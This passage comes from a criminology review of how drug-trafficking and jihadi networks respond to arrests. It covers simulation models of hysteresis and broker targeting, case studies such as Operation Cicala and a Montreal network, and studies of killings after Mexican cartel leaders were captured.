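Selective recruitment accounts for only part of the gap, because secure groups also earn less. Even without a major operation, about 85% of efficient groups survived for five years, compared with fewer than half of secure ones. The secure groups' survival rate also hardly changed with the size of the operation, so a secure group that could withstand losing a tenth of its members could often withstand losing many more.

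A second set of simulations assumed that secure groups' caution led to fewer, later and smaller police operations against them. Under this assumption, secure groups outlasted efficient groups at every level of arrests except the lowest. Manzi and Calderoni acknowledge that efficient groups would always do better unless more visible groups faced heavier policing. The result shows that secrecy can make up for slow recruitment if it provides this much protection, but it does not show that secrecy provides this much in practice.

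These two sets of results help explain how a group can be both robust and slow to recover. They also make it risky to judge an arrest strategy only by the groups that survive it. In the 2024 simulations, most groups that survived the arrest of packagers, retailers or random members regained their normal revenue within six months, but the averages leave out groups that had already collapsed. After the arrest of ten traffickers, average revenue appeared to grow remarkably because only a handful of groups remained in the average.

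The models also differ in whether they can be used to estimate recovery time. Each step in the Naples model represents one day, so its results can give a rough idea of how soon police would need to strike again. The method behind the darknet model has no fixed link to calendar time, so its results can show what the market becomes after an attack but not how long the change takes.

Even the Naples timings need caution, because the simulated group was compared with the real clan over the period before the large arrests. After two years, the simulated group had a median of 64 members, close to the clan's 66, and its sales were also realistic. This comparison tests how well the model simulates ordinary growth, not how quickly a group can recruit in the weeks after a raid.

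## Simulations in which members change their behaviour

A trafficker who loses a supplier can look for another, trade less, drop risky contacts or give up crime. Members of the simulated Dutch cannabis network could only look for a replacement. In other models, members weigh what they might earn against what they risk, so police can affect a group by changing those earnings or risks as well as by removing members.

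### Why crime may not return when pressure lifts

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. It is the main result of a model by van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2024), in *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency*. In this model, a crime needs one person in each of several roles, such as production, distribution and management. Everyone has a fixed role and chooses whether to be a criminal. Someone who chooses crime earns

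π = b − c if the people in all the other roles are also criminals, and −c if any of them is not.

Here b is the benefit and c is the cost, which covers the risk of detection and other losses, such as a lost shipment or trouble from a rival gang. Someone who stays out of crime has a payoff of zero.

People reconsider their choice one at a time. They look at the contacts they could work with, estimate the average payoff of each option, and switch with probability

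p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/ε)),

where Δ is how much more the alternative would pay and ε is the decision error. If ε is close to zero, people almost always take the better option. If it is very large, they might as well toss a coin.

Suppose there are three roles, everyone knows everyone else, and a fraction x of the people in each role are criminals. The chance that both of a person's partners are criminals is x², so crime is worthwhile on average only if bx² is greater than c. With the same b and c, crime can therefore be worthwhile where most people are criminals but not where few are.

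When decision errors are small, this produces two stable states over a range of costs, one with nearly everyone in crime and one with hardly anyone. In one example, an established criminal organisation survives until the cost reaches about 56% of the benefit, then collapses. It revives only if the cost falls below a much lower threshold.

The table shows a similar case, using the model's equation with three roles and a decision error one tenth the size of the benefit. The thresholds are then about 61% and 17%. Each row starts from the state the previous row ended in.

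| Cost as a share of benefit | Share of people who end up in crime |
|---|---|
| 20%, with crime already established | almost 100% |
| Raised to 40% | 99.7% |
| Raised to 65% | 0.2% |
| Lowered to 40% | 1.8% |
| Lowered to 20% | 14% |
| Lowered to 15% | almost 100% |

Police who have broken up such a group could therefore ease the pressure somewhat without undoing their success. But if they ease it too far, crime returns, and restoring the old level of pressure won't be enough to end it again.

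The same logic applies to operations that take people out of crime directly. At a cost of 40%, the established group has a critical mass of about 69%. If police remove a fifth of the population from crime, participation stays above that level and recovers. If they remove 35%, the rest give up too, because they can no longer rely on finding partners. At a cost of 20%, the critical mass is only about 40%, so even removing 35% would fail. An arrest campaign that fails by itself might succeed if police also made crime more costly.

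Van Elteren and colleagues suggest that changing how certain people are about their payoffs may work better than heavier punishment. In the example, when crime costs 40% of its benefit, tripling the decision error reduces participation from 99.7% to about 24%. When crime costs 20% of its benefit, the same change leaves about 85% of people in crime. The results differ because people who choose almost at random are criminals about half the time, so each criminal has a one-in-four chance of finding both partners. Crime is then worthwhile only if it costs less than a quarter of its benefit.

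Hysteresis in this model follows from the assumption that crime pays better when more people take part. If one person could commit the crime alone, the two thresholds would be the same. The assumption is reasonable for drug trafficking, which needs several kinds of specialist, but the model uses no data from real groups. It shows that hysteresis is possible, but not where the thresholds lie for an actual gang or whether police could tell which side of a threshold the gang was on.

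### Members who also choose their contacts

The 2024 model keeps everyone's ties fixed. *The Paradox of Intervention*, by the same three researchers, lets people change their ties. It was released as a preprint in January 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that December.

The researchers compared this model with Dutch police intelligence running to 2023. The preprint gives both 2006 and 2009 as the starting year. The researchers included only people who appeared in several independent sources and whose role was known. This cut the data from 8,995 entries to 603 and left a network of 295 people, which therefore covers a small and unusually well-documented part of Dutch organised crime.

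Police had recorded 20 roles, and some people had as many as nine. The researchers gave each person the role that best distinguished them. Someone who was both a trader and an electrician, for example, counted as an electrician, because traders are common. People on the map mostly had ties to people in other roles.

In the new model, a person can belong to several organisations at once, each made up of contacts and contacts of contacts who together fill every role. A criminal's payoff is

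π = b × (organisations whose members are all criminals) − c × (all organisations the person could join).

Non-criminals again earn zero. At each turn, a person reconsiders either whether to be a criminal or whether to add or drop one tie, using the same switching rule as before. A tie to someone who won't take part in crime can therefore add exposure without adding income.

The two models disagree about dense networks, probably because their cost rules differ. In the 2024 model, each criminal bore the same cost however many contacts they had. Denser networks could sustain crime at higher costs because people could more easily find partners for the missing roles. In the later model, a criminal's cost rose with the number of possible partnerships. Sparse networks were more resilient, and encouraging people to make more ties could destabilise crime. Neither model used a measurement of how much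 risk an extra contact creates.

The researchers calibrated the later model by adjusting the cost ratio and the decision error until the simulated network resembled the police map. They assumed that everyone on the map was a criminal. The best fit had a cost equal to 11% of the benefit and a decision error of 11. With this error, someone choosing between two options whose payoffs differ by 11 units picks the better one only 73% of the time. The simulated network was nearly twice as dense as the real one.

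The calibration used a single map combining all years of data. It tested whether these rules can produce a network like the Dutch one, but not whether they correctly predict what happens after an arrest.

### Arrests, informants and reintegration

The researchers simulated three kinds of intervention, applied between one and 20 times:

- An arrest removes all of a person's ties, although the person keeps a criminal strategy.
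- Cooperation turns a criminal into a non-criminal but leaves their ties in place, to represent recruiting an informant.
- Reintegration gives a person new ties to random people without changing whether they are a criminal.

The simulated arrests targeted people by betweenness, degree, closeness or role, or at random. Arresting people with high betweenness reduced crime more than any other arrest strategy. It initially reduced both criminal activity and the number of ties, but the effect faded as the remaining members adapted. After random arrests, many networks returned to their earlier state. Arresting people by role led to more crime in some runs and less in others.

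The results for informants are harder to interpret because the preprint lists recruiting people with high degree among the most effective interventions, but then states that recruiting at random gave the best outcome.

The betweenness result is useful because its model lets people respond to an arrest by changing both their contacts and their willingness to commit crimes. The result suggests that brokers are still better targets than random members when a group can adapt, but that arresting them once is not enough.

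However, the simulation also restricts new ties from the moment of the intervention. People who could previously form a tie with anyone can then do so only with contacts of their contacts, which represents greater caution. A before-and-after comparison therefore combines the effects of the arrests and the restriction. In a separate test, the restriction alone made the number of ties steadier, but that test set the decision error to zero, far from the calibrated value. Comparisons between targets are more reliable because the restriction is the same for every strategy.

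The restriction also makes arrests permanent, because an arrested member has no contacts left and so no contacts of contacts through whom to rejoin the network. The benefit of arresting brokers faded even though none of them could return.

The preprint's abstract compared reintegration to "deactivating nodes", but the abstract of the published version of *The Paradox of Intervention* describes it as increasing a person's connectivity, which matches what the researchers simulated. This makes the finding that reintegration can increase criminal coordination less surprising, because the simulated programme gives an active criminal more contacts, some of whom may be criminals too. A real programme would try to introduce people to employers and law-abiding friends, so this result is weak evidence about whether such programmes work.

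### Criminal opacity amplification

The best-known finding of *The Paradox of Intervention* is "criminal opacity amplification", in which an intervention increases criminal activity and makes the network less visible. The finding appears in both the preprint and the published abstract. In a press release, the University of Amsterdam says the network becomes harder to monitor just when enforcement pressure is highest.

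The model measures visibility only by link density, the share of possible ties that exist. Fewer ties might make a real group harder to trace, but the model does not test this because it does not simulate police observation.

The link between more crime and fewer ties is also partly built into the model. Non-criminals earn zero whatever ties they have, so they add and drop ties at random and tend towards having half of all possible ties. Exposure lowers criminals' payoffs, so they have a reason to keep fewer. If an intervention draws more people into crime, the total number of ties will tend to fall, even if nobody tries to hide from police. The preprint also reports that density rose when people gave up crime.

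The increase in crime depends on how the researchers measured it. They calculated the average level of crime before the intervention, then recorded the largest departure from that average at any later time, whether up or down. If crime fell by eight percentage points for most of the period after an arrest but briefly rose by ten, the run would count as an increase of ten points.

This measure can detect dangerous spikes that an average would hide. But in a model with so much random choice, some large departures would occur without any intervention. The researchers recorded the largest change in density separately, so a run can count as both more criminal and less visible even if the two changes happened at different times. According to the published abstract, failed interventions often caused only a temporary surge before activity returned to its earlier level.

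The press release states that the model reproduced a pattern in real intelligence data, in which a network under pressure becomes less visible but stays coordinated. The calibration described in the preprint does not support that claim, because it compared the model with only one map, not with a network before and after police acted. Criminal opacity amplification is better treated as a hypothesis. Testing it would require records of both contacts and criminal output from before and after an arrest.

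The researchers recommend that police keep monitoring a network after disrupting it instead of relying on a single large operation. This advice is based more on the finding that the benefit of arresting brokers faded than on the opacity result.

### Brokers with few ties

If criminals do keep fewer ties, the brokers who connect them may become harder to find. *Opportunistic Organization of Illicit Supply Chains* (Van der Zwet, Barros and colleagues, 2025) examines brokers in a model that separates whom members know from whom they trade with.

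Each simulation has 40 people in overlapping groups of three, five or seven. Each person chooses one step in a supply chain, such as importing or selling, and trades with acquaintances who do the step before or after it. Nobody can pass on more than they receive. The chain's output is its maximum flow, the largest quantity that can travel from the first step to the last. Police can reduce this output by removing people.

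Members want to trade more but also to limit their exposure. Person i accepts deals only while Dᵢ/uᵢ ≤ Rᵢ, where Dᵢ is their total volume of transactions, uᵢ is their payoff and Rᵢ is their tolerance for risk. Someone with a low Rᵢ keeps only the most profitable deals.

Groups with a higher tolerance for risk produced more. Van der Zwet and colleagues point out that police interventions in their model don't increase with the number of deals, so risk-takers raise output without attracting extra policing to the group as a whole. If they did attract more, it would be less certain that risk-tolerant groups produce more.

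The study defines a low-visibility broker as someone with above-average betweenness and below-average degree. X is the only one in the group of nine, with two ties (the average is 3.1) and a betweenness of 16 (the average is 5.1). Across 64,800 simulations, supply chains with at least one such broker tended to have higher output than those without. The difference was greatest in networks made up of large groups, which depended on a few people to connect them.

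However, no member of the simulated network becomes a low-visibility broker by choosing to hide. Members can change their trading partners and their step in the supply chain, but not whom they know. A random procedure determines who knows whom, and this changes only when police remove someone and a newcomer arrives. The results suggest that inconspicuous brokers can be important to a supply chain, but they don't show that police pressure makes brokers keep a lower profile.

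Van der Zwet and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing whom to remove, neither of which requires a map of the network. One removes people at random. The other removes a random person, then one of that person's contacts, then one of the second person's contacts, and so on until there is no further contact to remove. In networks of small groups, following contacts reduced output more than random removal did. In networks of larger groups, the results were mixed, probably because people had more alternative connections.

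Following leads may reach brokers whom a ranking would miss. In the group of nine, X has only two ties, but any trail of leads from one foursome to the other has to pass through X. Fewer low-visibility brokers remained when simulated police followed leads than when they removed people at random, at least in networks of small groups. The simulated police always know a removed person's contacts, whereas real investigators would have to discover them.

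Van der Zwet and colleagues also conclude that, to do lasting damage, police must remove people faster than the network can adapt. This follows almost directly from the replacement rule. A newcomer joins every time police remove someone, so the population stays at 40 and no strategy can shrink the group. Police removed one person every two or four steps, but a step has no fixed length in days, so the model can't be used to work out how often police should act. The researchers describe the work as "rather theoretical".

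### How exposure changes the ranking of cautious groups

In Manzi and Calderoni's Naples simulations, which ran each setting 1,000 times, efficient groups usually survived a single large raid more often than secure ones, unless the raid arrested most of their members. They did so even though they faced the same raid and more routine arrests. Each month, an efficient group had a 90% chance of losing one member to a minor arrest, compared with 10% for a secure group, or about eleven arrests a year compared with one.

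In the second set of simulations, where more cautious groups attract less policing, efficient groups could expect an average of 2.5 large raids over the five years, while secure groups could expect one. When police aimed to arrest 20% of members, they caught 22–24% of an efficient group but only 16–18% of a secure one.

The table shows how this changed survival. The figures for different raids are approximate because they combine the survival rates after identical raids with the percentage changes that Manzi and Calderoni report.

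| Intended share arrested | Efficient, identical raid | Efficient, different raids | Secure, identical raid | Secure, different raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.1% | about 26% | 16.5% | about 21% |
| 60% | 10.4% | about 3% | 12.4% | about 13% |

The extra raids seem to be the main reason secure groups overtook efficient ones at all but the lowest level of arrests. Among groups raided only once, with an intended arrest rate of 20%, just over 40% of efficient groups survived, compared with fewer than 30% of secure ones.

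No data show how many more raids an efficient group would attract. Manzi and Calderoni tried several plausible combinations and chose one that fitted the theory that efficient groups are more exposed.

The change in ranking also depends on which groups Manzi and Calderoni compared. Their model places groups on a scale from 0 (maximum security) to 1 (maximum efficiency), with the "secure" groups at 0.4 and the "efficient" ones at 0.8. They left the extremes out of their main comparison because outcomes there varied too little to be informative. More than 95% of groups at 0 or 0.2 failed under all conditions, while only about 20% of those at 1 failed, even under intensive policing. Moderate caution can therefore help a group in this model, but the most cautious groups nearly always fail and the least cautious usually survive.

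### Early and repeated raids

The same simulations support raiding groups early and repeatedly, but how much either helps is uncertain. The comparison between one raid and several probably understates the damage from repeated raids, because the survival rates exclude groups that collapsed before facing every raid the model had scheduled for them. Across all arrest levels, the model scheduled at least two raids for 77% of efficient groups, but only 19% survived long enough to face a second.

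The comparison between early and late raids probably has the opposite bias. Groups raided late have little time left to fail. They are also a selected set, because any group raided in the last of the seven periods has already survived more than four years, while weaker groups have failed. Secure and efficient groups had similar survival rates in those late periods, as these two biases would lead us to expect.

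Even so, early raids could plausibly do more damage, because a young group has fewer people to take over lost work and has had less time to build up the cash it needs to survive. Following every group for the same number of months after its raid would show how much of the difference comes from these disadvantages.

Manzi and Calderoni also suggest that groups under pressure tend to move towards less efficient but safer arrangements. Their model can't test this, because every group keeps the same balance between efficiency and safety throughout. Members choose partners and decide when to buy drugs, but a raid never makes the group more cautious. In *The Paradox of Intervention*, by contrast, people can drop risky ties or leave crime as their circumstances change.

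Manzi and Calderoni argue that their random arrests resemble real crackdowns, in which police have incomplete information and face legal and practical constraints. Random arrests also let them compare types of group without the choice of targets affecting the result. But because the arrests are random, the findings don't show whether police should target hubs, brokers or anyone else in particular.

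The model could be used to test targeted arrests. It already tracks each member's degree and closeness, which members use to choose partners, and it could rank people for arrest by the same measures. Such a test would be valuable because the existing simulations disagree. Arresting brokers reduced crime the most in the calibrated Dutch model, whereas Duxbury and Haynie found that diffuse attacks on an online drug market could outperform attacks on its hubs. The two studies differ in their data, recovery rules and kind of crime, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains the disagreement.

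## Criminal networks observed before and after an arrest

Simulations of recovery disagree partly because researchers have to guess how members will react to an arrest. Observing a real group before and after arrests would provide evidence, but an investigation normally ends when the arrests begin. Police stop listening and prosecutors write up the case just as any recovery would start. Berlusconi (2021) points out in *Come at the king, you best not miss* that police seldom gather relevant information once they have removed a key member.

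The few exceptions come from unusual circumstances. Police in Montreal put off arrests, one Italian police force arrested a man while another was still watching him, and overlapping Dutch investigations covered the same people for several years.

### Eleven seizures and no arrests

Morselli and Petit (2007) studied a network that imported drugs through Montreal and whose communications police intercepted for two years. Police seized 11 shipments during that time but arrested nobody until the final phase, so the traffickers spent most of the investigation adjusting to the losses.

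*A Synthetic Network Generator for Covert Network Analytics* (2020), which uses the same data, reports that the investigation ran from 1994 to 1996 and concerned the West End Gang, which dealt in hashish and cocaine. The gang's boss and three managers had the highest relative betweenness of its members, which the paper takes as a sign that the gang put efficiency first.

Morselli and Petit found that as police pressure continued, the network became less centralised and different people came to occupy its critical positions.

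Morselli and Petit argue that under intensive surveillance, this kind of flexibility, usually considered a sign of resilience, may contribute to a heavier defeat. The likely reason is that a group that keeps adapting also keeps communicating. Each new courier or go-between brings another person to the attention of police, and a group that survives its tenth seizure has given them far more evidence than one that gave up after its first. The argument depends on police being able to keep listening, since without the wiretaps the same flexibility would have kept the drugs moving.

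The traffickers' financial losses from the seizures are hard to estimate. In a 2009 chapter on the case, Morselli had no import prices, so he valued the lost drugs at wholesale prices. This overstates the losses, because it counts what the traffickers would have earned from the drugs instead of what they had paid for them. The intercepted conversations were also too ambiguous to show how members shared the losses, so nobody can check whether those who lost their central positions had lost the most money.

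The case is also only indirect evidence about arrests. A seizure costs a group money and may make its members suspect an informant, but the supplier keeps the same contacts and the courier can still make deliveries. The Montreal traffickers had to rearrange their work under pressure, but until the end they never had to replace an imprisoned member.

### Operation Cicala

The Italian traffickers in Operation Cicala had to replace a man known as N3 after his arrest. Berlusconi compared the whole network before and after the arrest, and Catlin and colleagues later used the case to show how members' positions shift during an investigation.

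N3 owned a transport company, and his couriers often brought drugs from Spain to Italy hidden among legal goods in its trucks. He had 26 direct ties, more than anyone else, and the highest betweenness, because he connected suppliers in Spain with wholesale dealers in Italy. Police guided by either measure would have arrested him first.

N3's arrest resulted from poor coordination between anti-mafia investigators in Reggio Calabria and Trento. Reggio Calabria was running Operation Cicala while Trento had N3 under surveillance in a separate case. In June 2009, Trento decided to wrap up its case and had him arrested. Reggio Calabria kept monitoring everyone else until July 2010. The mistake was useful for research because the timing of the arrest depended on progress in Trento and probably had little to do with the group's strength at the time.

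Berlusconi divided the investigation into one phase before the arrest and two after it.

| | Before the arrest | First phase after | Second phase after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in days | 217 | 197 | 197 |
| Members | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Ties | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Average ties per member | 4.63 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Most ties held by one member | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Degree centralisation | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
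| Drug consignments | 10 organised, half of them seized | 1 completed | 3 organised, at least 1 seized |

The network became sparser and less centralised, partly as a direct result of removing N3. Deleting N3 from the first map removes 26 ties and leaves 120 among 62 people, or about 3.9 per person. This accounts for a little over half of the fall in average ties. The rest must come from changes in other people's behaviour or in what police were able to hear.

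A removal test would leave those 62 people and 120 ties. The real network had 68 people and 110 ties in the second phase. Only 27 people appear in both of the first two phases, so 36 of the original members disappeared from the record and 41 others joined it. Berlusconi's overlap figures imply that only 37 ties carried over, so about two-thirds of the second-phase ties were new.

Turnover was just as high later, so the arrest may not have caused this upheaval. Of everyone present in the phase before the arrest or the phase after it, 26.0% were present in both. The figure was 25.5% for the second and third phases, between which Berlusconi reports no arrest of similar importance. For ties, the figures were 16.9% and 15.5%. Many buyers and couriers may have joined for a deal or two and then left, regardless of what police did.

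#### A fall in imports and a partial recovery

Before the arrest, the group organised nine cocaine consignments of 5.2 to 14.6 kilos each and one hashish consignment of 225 kilos. In the next phase it made only one import, of 6.8 kilos of cocaine. Activity then picked up, with 12 kilos of cocaine in March 2010, another cocaine import in May and 61 kilos of hashish in June, which police seized.

The ten consignments counted before the arrest include those that police intercepted, so comparing them with the one afterwards exaggerates the fall. About five got through before the arrest and one in the phase after it, which is still a steep drop over periods of similar length. This is the best evidence from any of these cases that arresting a hub and broker can reduce a group's output for months.

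An analyst could not have detected the recovery in trafficking from the network's structure alone. Between the second and third phases, the group went from one import to three, although its membership fell by 13 and the average number of ties per member hardly changed.

#### Dividing up one man's work

No single person took over from N3, although simulations often give an arrested person's contacts to one successor. The group lost its link to some Romanian suppliers he had dealt with, but kept other contacts in Spain, where a member known as N4 acted as an intermediary throughout the investigation. It could no longer use N3's trucks, so it smuggled drugs by car.

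Catlin and colleagues describe how other people's roles changed. From October 2009, the nephew of N2, another leading trafficker, began acting as a go-between for his uncle and a third trafficker in buying and reselling drugs. A man who had started as a buyer became a supplier of hashish, and two of his associates also became more prominent. A courier and a helper who had worked with N3 faded from the network. Catlin and colleagues suggest arresting people who are becoming more important and approaching those who are becoming less important as possible informants.

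When N3 was arrested, the network lost his trucks as well as his contacts, so the fall in imports cannot show which loss mattered more. Social capital targeting and human capital targeting would both have selected him. Testing the two approaches separately would require a broker with no transport company, or a transport company owner with few contacts.

#### The role of family

Berlusconi fitted an exponential random graph model to each phase to find out what made two people likely to work together. The model estimates how much a shared characteristic, such as being related, raises the odds of a tie, given the other ties in the network. Kinship had by far the largest effect of any shared characteristic. Before the arrest, the odds of working together were about 13 times higher for relatives than for otherwise similar pairs. The ratio fell to about 7 in the next phase and rose to about 28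 in the last.

Family connections were therefore important to the group both before and after N3's arrest. They can help a group recover by supplying people its members already trust, as with N2's nephew, but they can also spread the damage from an arrest. N3's wife and two sons had been active in the business, and all three lost prominence after his arrest. Fear of arrest, the loss of the family company or N3's absence could each explain this, but the reason is not given in the court documents.

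#### Did members become more cautious?

Berlusconi concludes that the group chose security over efficiency after the arrest. N2, for example, stopped contacting some buyers in Calabria directly and instead exchanged messages through N1, who lived there and could arrange meetings. In the statistical models, high-status members were significantly more likely than low-status ones to form ties before the arrest, but not in the phase after it. Chains of indirect contact became statistically significant only in the last phase.

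The evidence that high-status members stepped back is weak. The estimated effect of high status fell only from 0.51 to 0.40, and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.2, so the effect may not have changed at all. Berlusconi acknowledges that separate models cannot explain changes over time. The estimated effect of belonging to the 'Ndrangheta changed more clearly in the last phase, falling from 0.25 to −0.79. At −0.79, membership more than halved a person's odds of having a given tie. This change came at least six months after N3's arrest, so it may have been a response to something else.

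The wiretaps also suggest that some of the caution predated the arrest. The number of calls began to fall in May 2009, a month earlier. Members had used code words and changed SIM cards from the start, and N3 himself had warned an associate that their phones were tapped. Berlusconi found no change in these precautions after the arrest. Drug seizures, which had been going on for months, are an obvious alternative explanation for the drop in calls.

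Removing the person who ranked first on both standard measures reduced the network's trade for a time. The network ended in July 2010, when police arrested most of its members.

### Two jihadi networks

In *Dynamics and disruption*, Diviák, van Nassau and colleagues (2022) compared two Dutch jihadi networks before and after police action. They found that the network with 57 members became less cohesive, while the one with 26 became more cohesive. *Structure, positions and mechanisms*, a companion study, notes that both networks included people who had planned acts of terrorism.

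An earlier version of the comparison, in *Criminal networks* (Diviák, 2019), explains what happened to each. The data come from 15 partly overlapping police investigations between 2002 and 2006, so the record continues after the first arrests. A tie means that two people were in touch in person, by phone or online.

Police acted against the larger network after one member carried out a terrorist act in late 2004, arresting more than a dozen people. The action against the smaller network was much more limited. Three of its members left at the end of 2005 to support jihad in a foreign conflict area, but local authorities detained them and sent them back to the Netherlands.

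| | Larger network, before | Larger network, after | Smaller network, before | Smaller network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ties per member | 8.67 | 2.77 | 2.69 | 6.08 |
| Members with no ties | 0 | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| Degree centralisation | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Average distance between connected members | 2.25 | 2.03 | 2.82 | 1.78 |
| Modularity | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The larger network lost over two-thirds of its ties, and nearly half its members had none left. But the published averages and overlap figures imply that roughly 47 of the 79 ties in the second period were new. The new core included several married couples and two especially active men from the network's early days, one of whom had been among those arrested and had sworn revenge.

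Some of the apparent collapse may come from the unequal lengths of the two periods. The first runs from 2002 to the end of 2004, and the second covers only 2005. Police had up to three times as long in the first period to record at least one contact between any two people, so the map would probably have looked sparser in the second even if nobody had changed their behaviour. This probably does not explain the whole decline, since more than a dozen people were arrested, but the size of the real decline is uncertain.

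The smaller network had started as two subgroups linked by an older man known for recruiting. After the three travellers came back, the subgroups merged into one network with a dense core. A married couple who hosted meetings in their apartment seem to have taken over leadership from the older man. One subgroup had grown disappointed with his help and eventually excommunicated him.

This resembles what would happen in the group of nine if A and E fell out with X and then contacted each other. The two groups ended up closer than before, which shows that losing a broker can do something other than isolate them. However, police did not remove this broker, and the members' quarrel with him could have united them even if no one had stopped the travellers. The change is therefore poor evidence that arrests strengthen a network.

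#### Friends of friends

Diviák also used a stochastic actor-oriented model to examine how individual members chose their contacts. The model treats the change from one map to the next as the result of many small decisions to add or drop a tie. In both networks, members tended to connect with people who already shared a contact with them. In the larger network, they also tended to connect with people who had been their friends or relatives before their involvement in jihadi activity.

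These tendencies suggest who will find whom after an arrest. In the group of nine, A and E share X as a contact, so they are more likely to meet than B and F, who have no contact in common. A network held together by one broker may therefore be easier to repair than it looks on a map, provided the two sides already know about each other through the broker.

Members of the larger network showed no sign of avoiding people with a history of arrests or house searches for terrorism, and the estimated effect of that history was close to zero. When members of a group share a strong commitment, an arrest may do little to make others avoid the person arrested. Drug traffickers might worry more that someone just released had made a deal with police. This difference cannot be tested with the Dutch data.

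### The conflict with Duijn's prediction

Duijn and colleagues predicted from simulations of Dutch cannabis growers that a network would become more efficient after disruption. Berlusconi found the opposite in Operation Cicala, where ties became sparser, chains of contact longer and imports less frequent. The Montreal network also decentralised, though in response to seizures. Only the smaller jihadi network changed in the predicted direction, and the action against it directly affected just three of its members.

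Part of the conflict is about measurement. In the larger jihadi network, the average distance between connected members fell after the arrests, even as the network as a whole broke up. The shorter distance looks like a gain in efficiency because the calculation leaves out the 27 of 57 members with no ties. With only 30 members still connected to anyone, at most 27% of all pairs could reach each other, so global efficiency, which counts each unreachable pair as zero, would have fallen sharply.

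Berlusconi suggests that simulations underestimate how hard it is to recruit replacements. They may treat any available criminal as a candidate, whereas real traffickers look for someone they trust. The Cicala group also had to find people with particular resources, change its method of transport and set up new distribution chains. A model that only reassigns ties leaves out most of this work.

The Cicala traffickers may also have had less room to improve than the cannabis growers, because they organised ten consignments in about seven months before N3's arrest.

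Duijn's prediction could still be right over a longer period. Police ended the Cicala network 13 months after N3's arrest, when its trade was already recovering, so nobody knows how it would have looked after three years. The observed cases are evidence against a quick gain in efficiency after a group loses a key member, but they do not rule out a slower one.

Historical groups have become both more and less centralised under pressure, so a single rule about how networks respond to police seems unlikely to hold. Diviák cites research in which an Indonesian terrorist network fell apart after losing its central figure, Noordin Top, while militant suffragettes in Britain split into more separate cells under pressure. The Provisional IRA instead increasingly took the form of a central core with a periphery around it.

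### Separating the effect of an arrest from everything else

Measuring the effect of an arrest requires some idea of what would have happened without it. None of these studies has a comparison group of similar criminals whom police watched but left alone. The closest is a drug-trafficking network that Bright and Delaney studied in 2013. Berlusconi describes it as under constant surveillance but never directly targeted, and it moved from security towards efficiency as its profits grew. Diviák cites the same network as an example of one that grew denser in response to disruption, but if police never targeted it, its increased density is weak evidence of how disruption affects networks.

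Comparing Bright and Delaney's case with Cicala suggests that police pressure, and not just the passage of time, makes traffickers more cautious. But the two networks also differed in many other ways, including the people involved and the markets they served.

Even in Cicala, the group faced repeated seizures as well as N3's arrest. The seizures cost it money, so it brought in new buyers to finance further imports, which would by itself change who appeared in the observed network. The seizures may also have discouraged some buyers from staying. Berlusconi accepts that they may have contributed to the changes after N3's arrest, but their effect can't be separated from that of the arrest using only one network.

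Police may also have missed some of the group's later activity. The number of tapped phone lines rose throughout the investigation, and members rarely mentioned calls that police had not intercepted. Berlusconi takes this as a sign that investigators found most of the new recruits, but cannot rule out that they missed some people and shipments. The risk is greatest just after the arrest. N3 had been under surveillance, and people targeted by police had two to three times the odds of a recorded tie. Some of the 36 people who disappeared from the recorded network may have kept trafficking but stopped talking to anyone whose calls police could hear.

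If so, imports fell less and recovered faster than was recorded. But the growing number of taps may also have revealed activity in 2010 that police would have missed a year earlier, in which case some of the apparent recovery would reflect better surveillance.

These cases also give little help in choosing between targets. The one major arrest in Cicala was of a man who was the leading hub, the leading broker and the owner of the trucks. Nobody knows whether arresting N2, N4 or an ordinary courier in June 2009 would have reduced imports as much. Answering that would require records of many groups that lost different kinds of members, with surveillance continuing for a similar time after each arrest.

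## Effects of arresting leaders and closing platforms on groups and markets

Mexico's drug war and several decades of insurgency provide records of many captures and killings, but no network maps. Researchers know each target's rank but not their contacts, so they can't tell whether the target was a hub or a broker. They also measure different outcomes: killings, the end of a war, or the price of cocaine.

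### Killings in Mexico after the loss of a leader

In December 2006, Mexico's new president sent troops against the country's drug cartels and made capturing or killing their leaders a central aim. The national homicide rate had been stable for years. It began to climb in January 2008, the month the government captured its first top cartel leader, and by the end of 2010 it was 150% higher than before the campaign.

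That timing doesn't show that captures cause killings, because conflict may lead to captures instead. Poiré and Martínez argued in 2011 that the government tended to intervene where cartels were already fighting over territory. A cartel with internal splits may also be easier for investigators to penetrate.

Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, tried to separate the two. They studied 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants, the regional managers below them, whom the government captured or killed between December 2006 and the end of 2010. One comparison used only places that lost a leader at some point, with those yet to lose one serving as controls for those that had just lost one. The other compared each affected municipality with a synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected municipalities whose homicides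 had followed a similar course over the previous five and a half years.

Death certificates don't record whether a cartel was involved, so the researchers counted killings of males aged 15 to 39, which tracked the government's tally of drug-related deaths most closely. They counted all other killings separately. The table shows the changes relative to the synthetic controls. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

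| Person removed and period | Males aged 15–39 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, months 1–6 | +36.5% | +34.0% |
| Leader, months 7–12 | +19.4%* | +33.6%* |
| Lieutenant, months 1–6 | +9.2%* | +2.4%* |
| Lieutenant, months 7–12 | −8.3%* | −3.9%* |

Only 13 municipalities lost a leader, so the estimates are imprecise. Based on the standard error, the plausible increase for young men in the first six months ranges from 7% to 75%. For lieutenants, the same calculation gives a range from −8% to +29%. The ranges overlap, so the difference between leaders and lieutenants is less certain than it appears in the table.

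In the working paper *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015) used only the first capture from each of five cartels or alliances, because one capture can lead to others, which makes later captures harder to interpret. They compared each cartel's territory with the 2,224 municipalities where no cartel had been present before the war, and with the territory of cartels that had not yet had a capture.

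The homicide rate rose by roughly 60–80% in the municipality where the capture took place and stayed high for at least a year. In more distant places where the same cartel operated, it rose by 7% at first and by 18% after a year. Neighbouring municipalities without that cartel had no significant increase. This suggests that the effect spread through the organisation and not simply through the region. Homicides had not been rising unusually before the captures, and the increase was concentrated among males aged 15 to 59. Domestic violence and infant mortality, which a capture should not affect, did not change.

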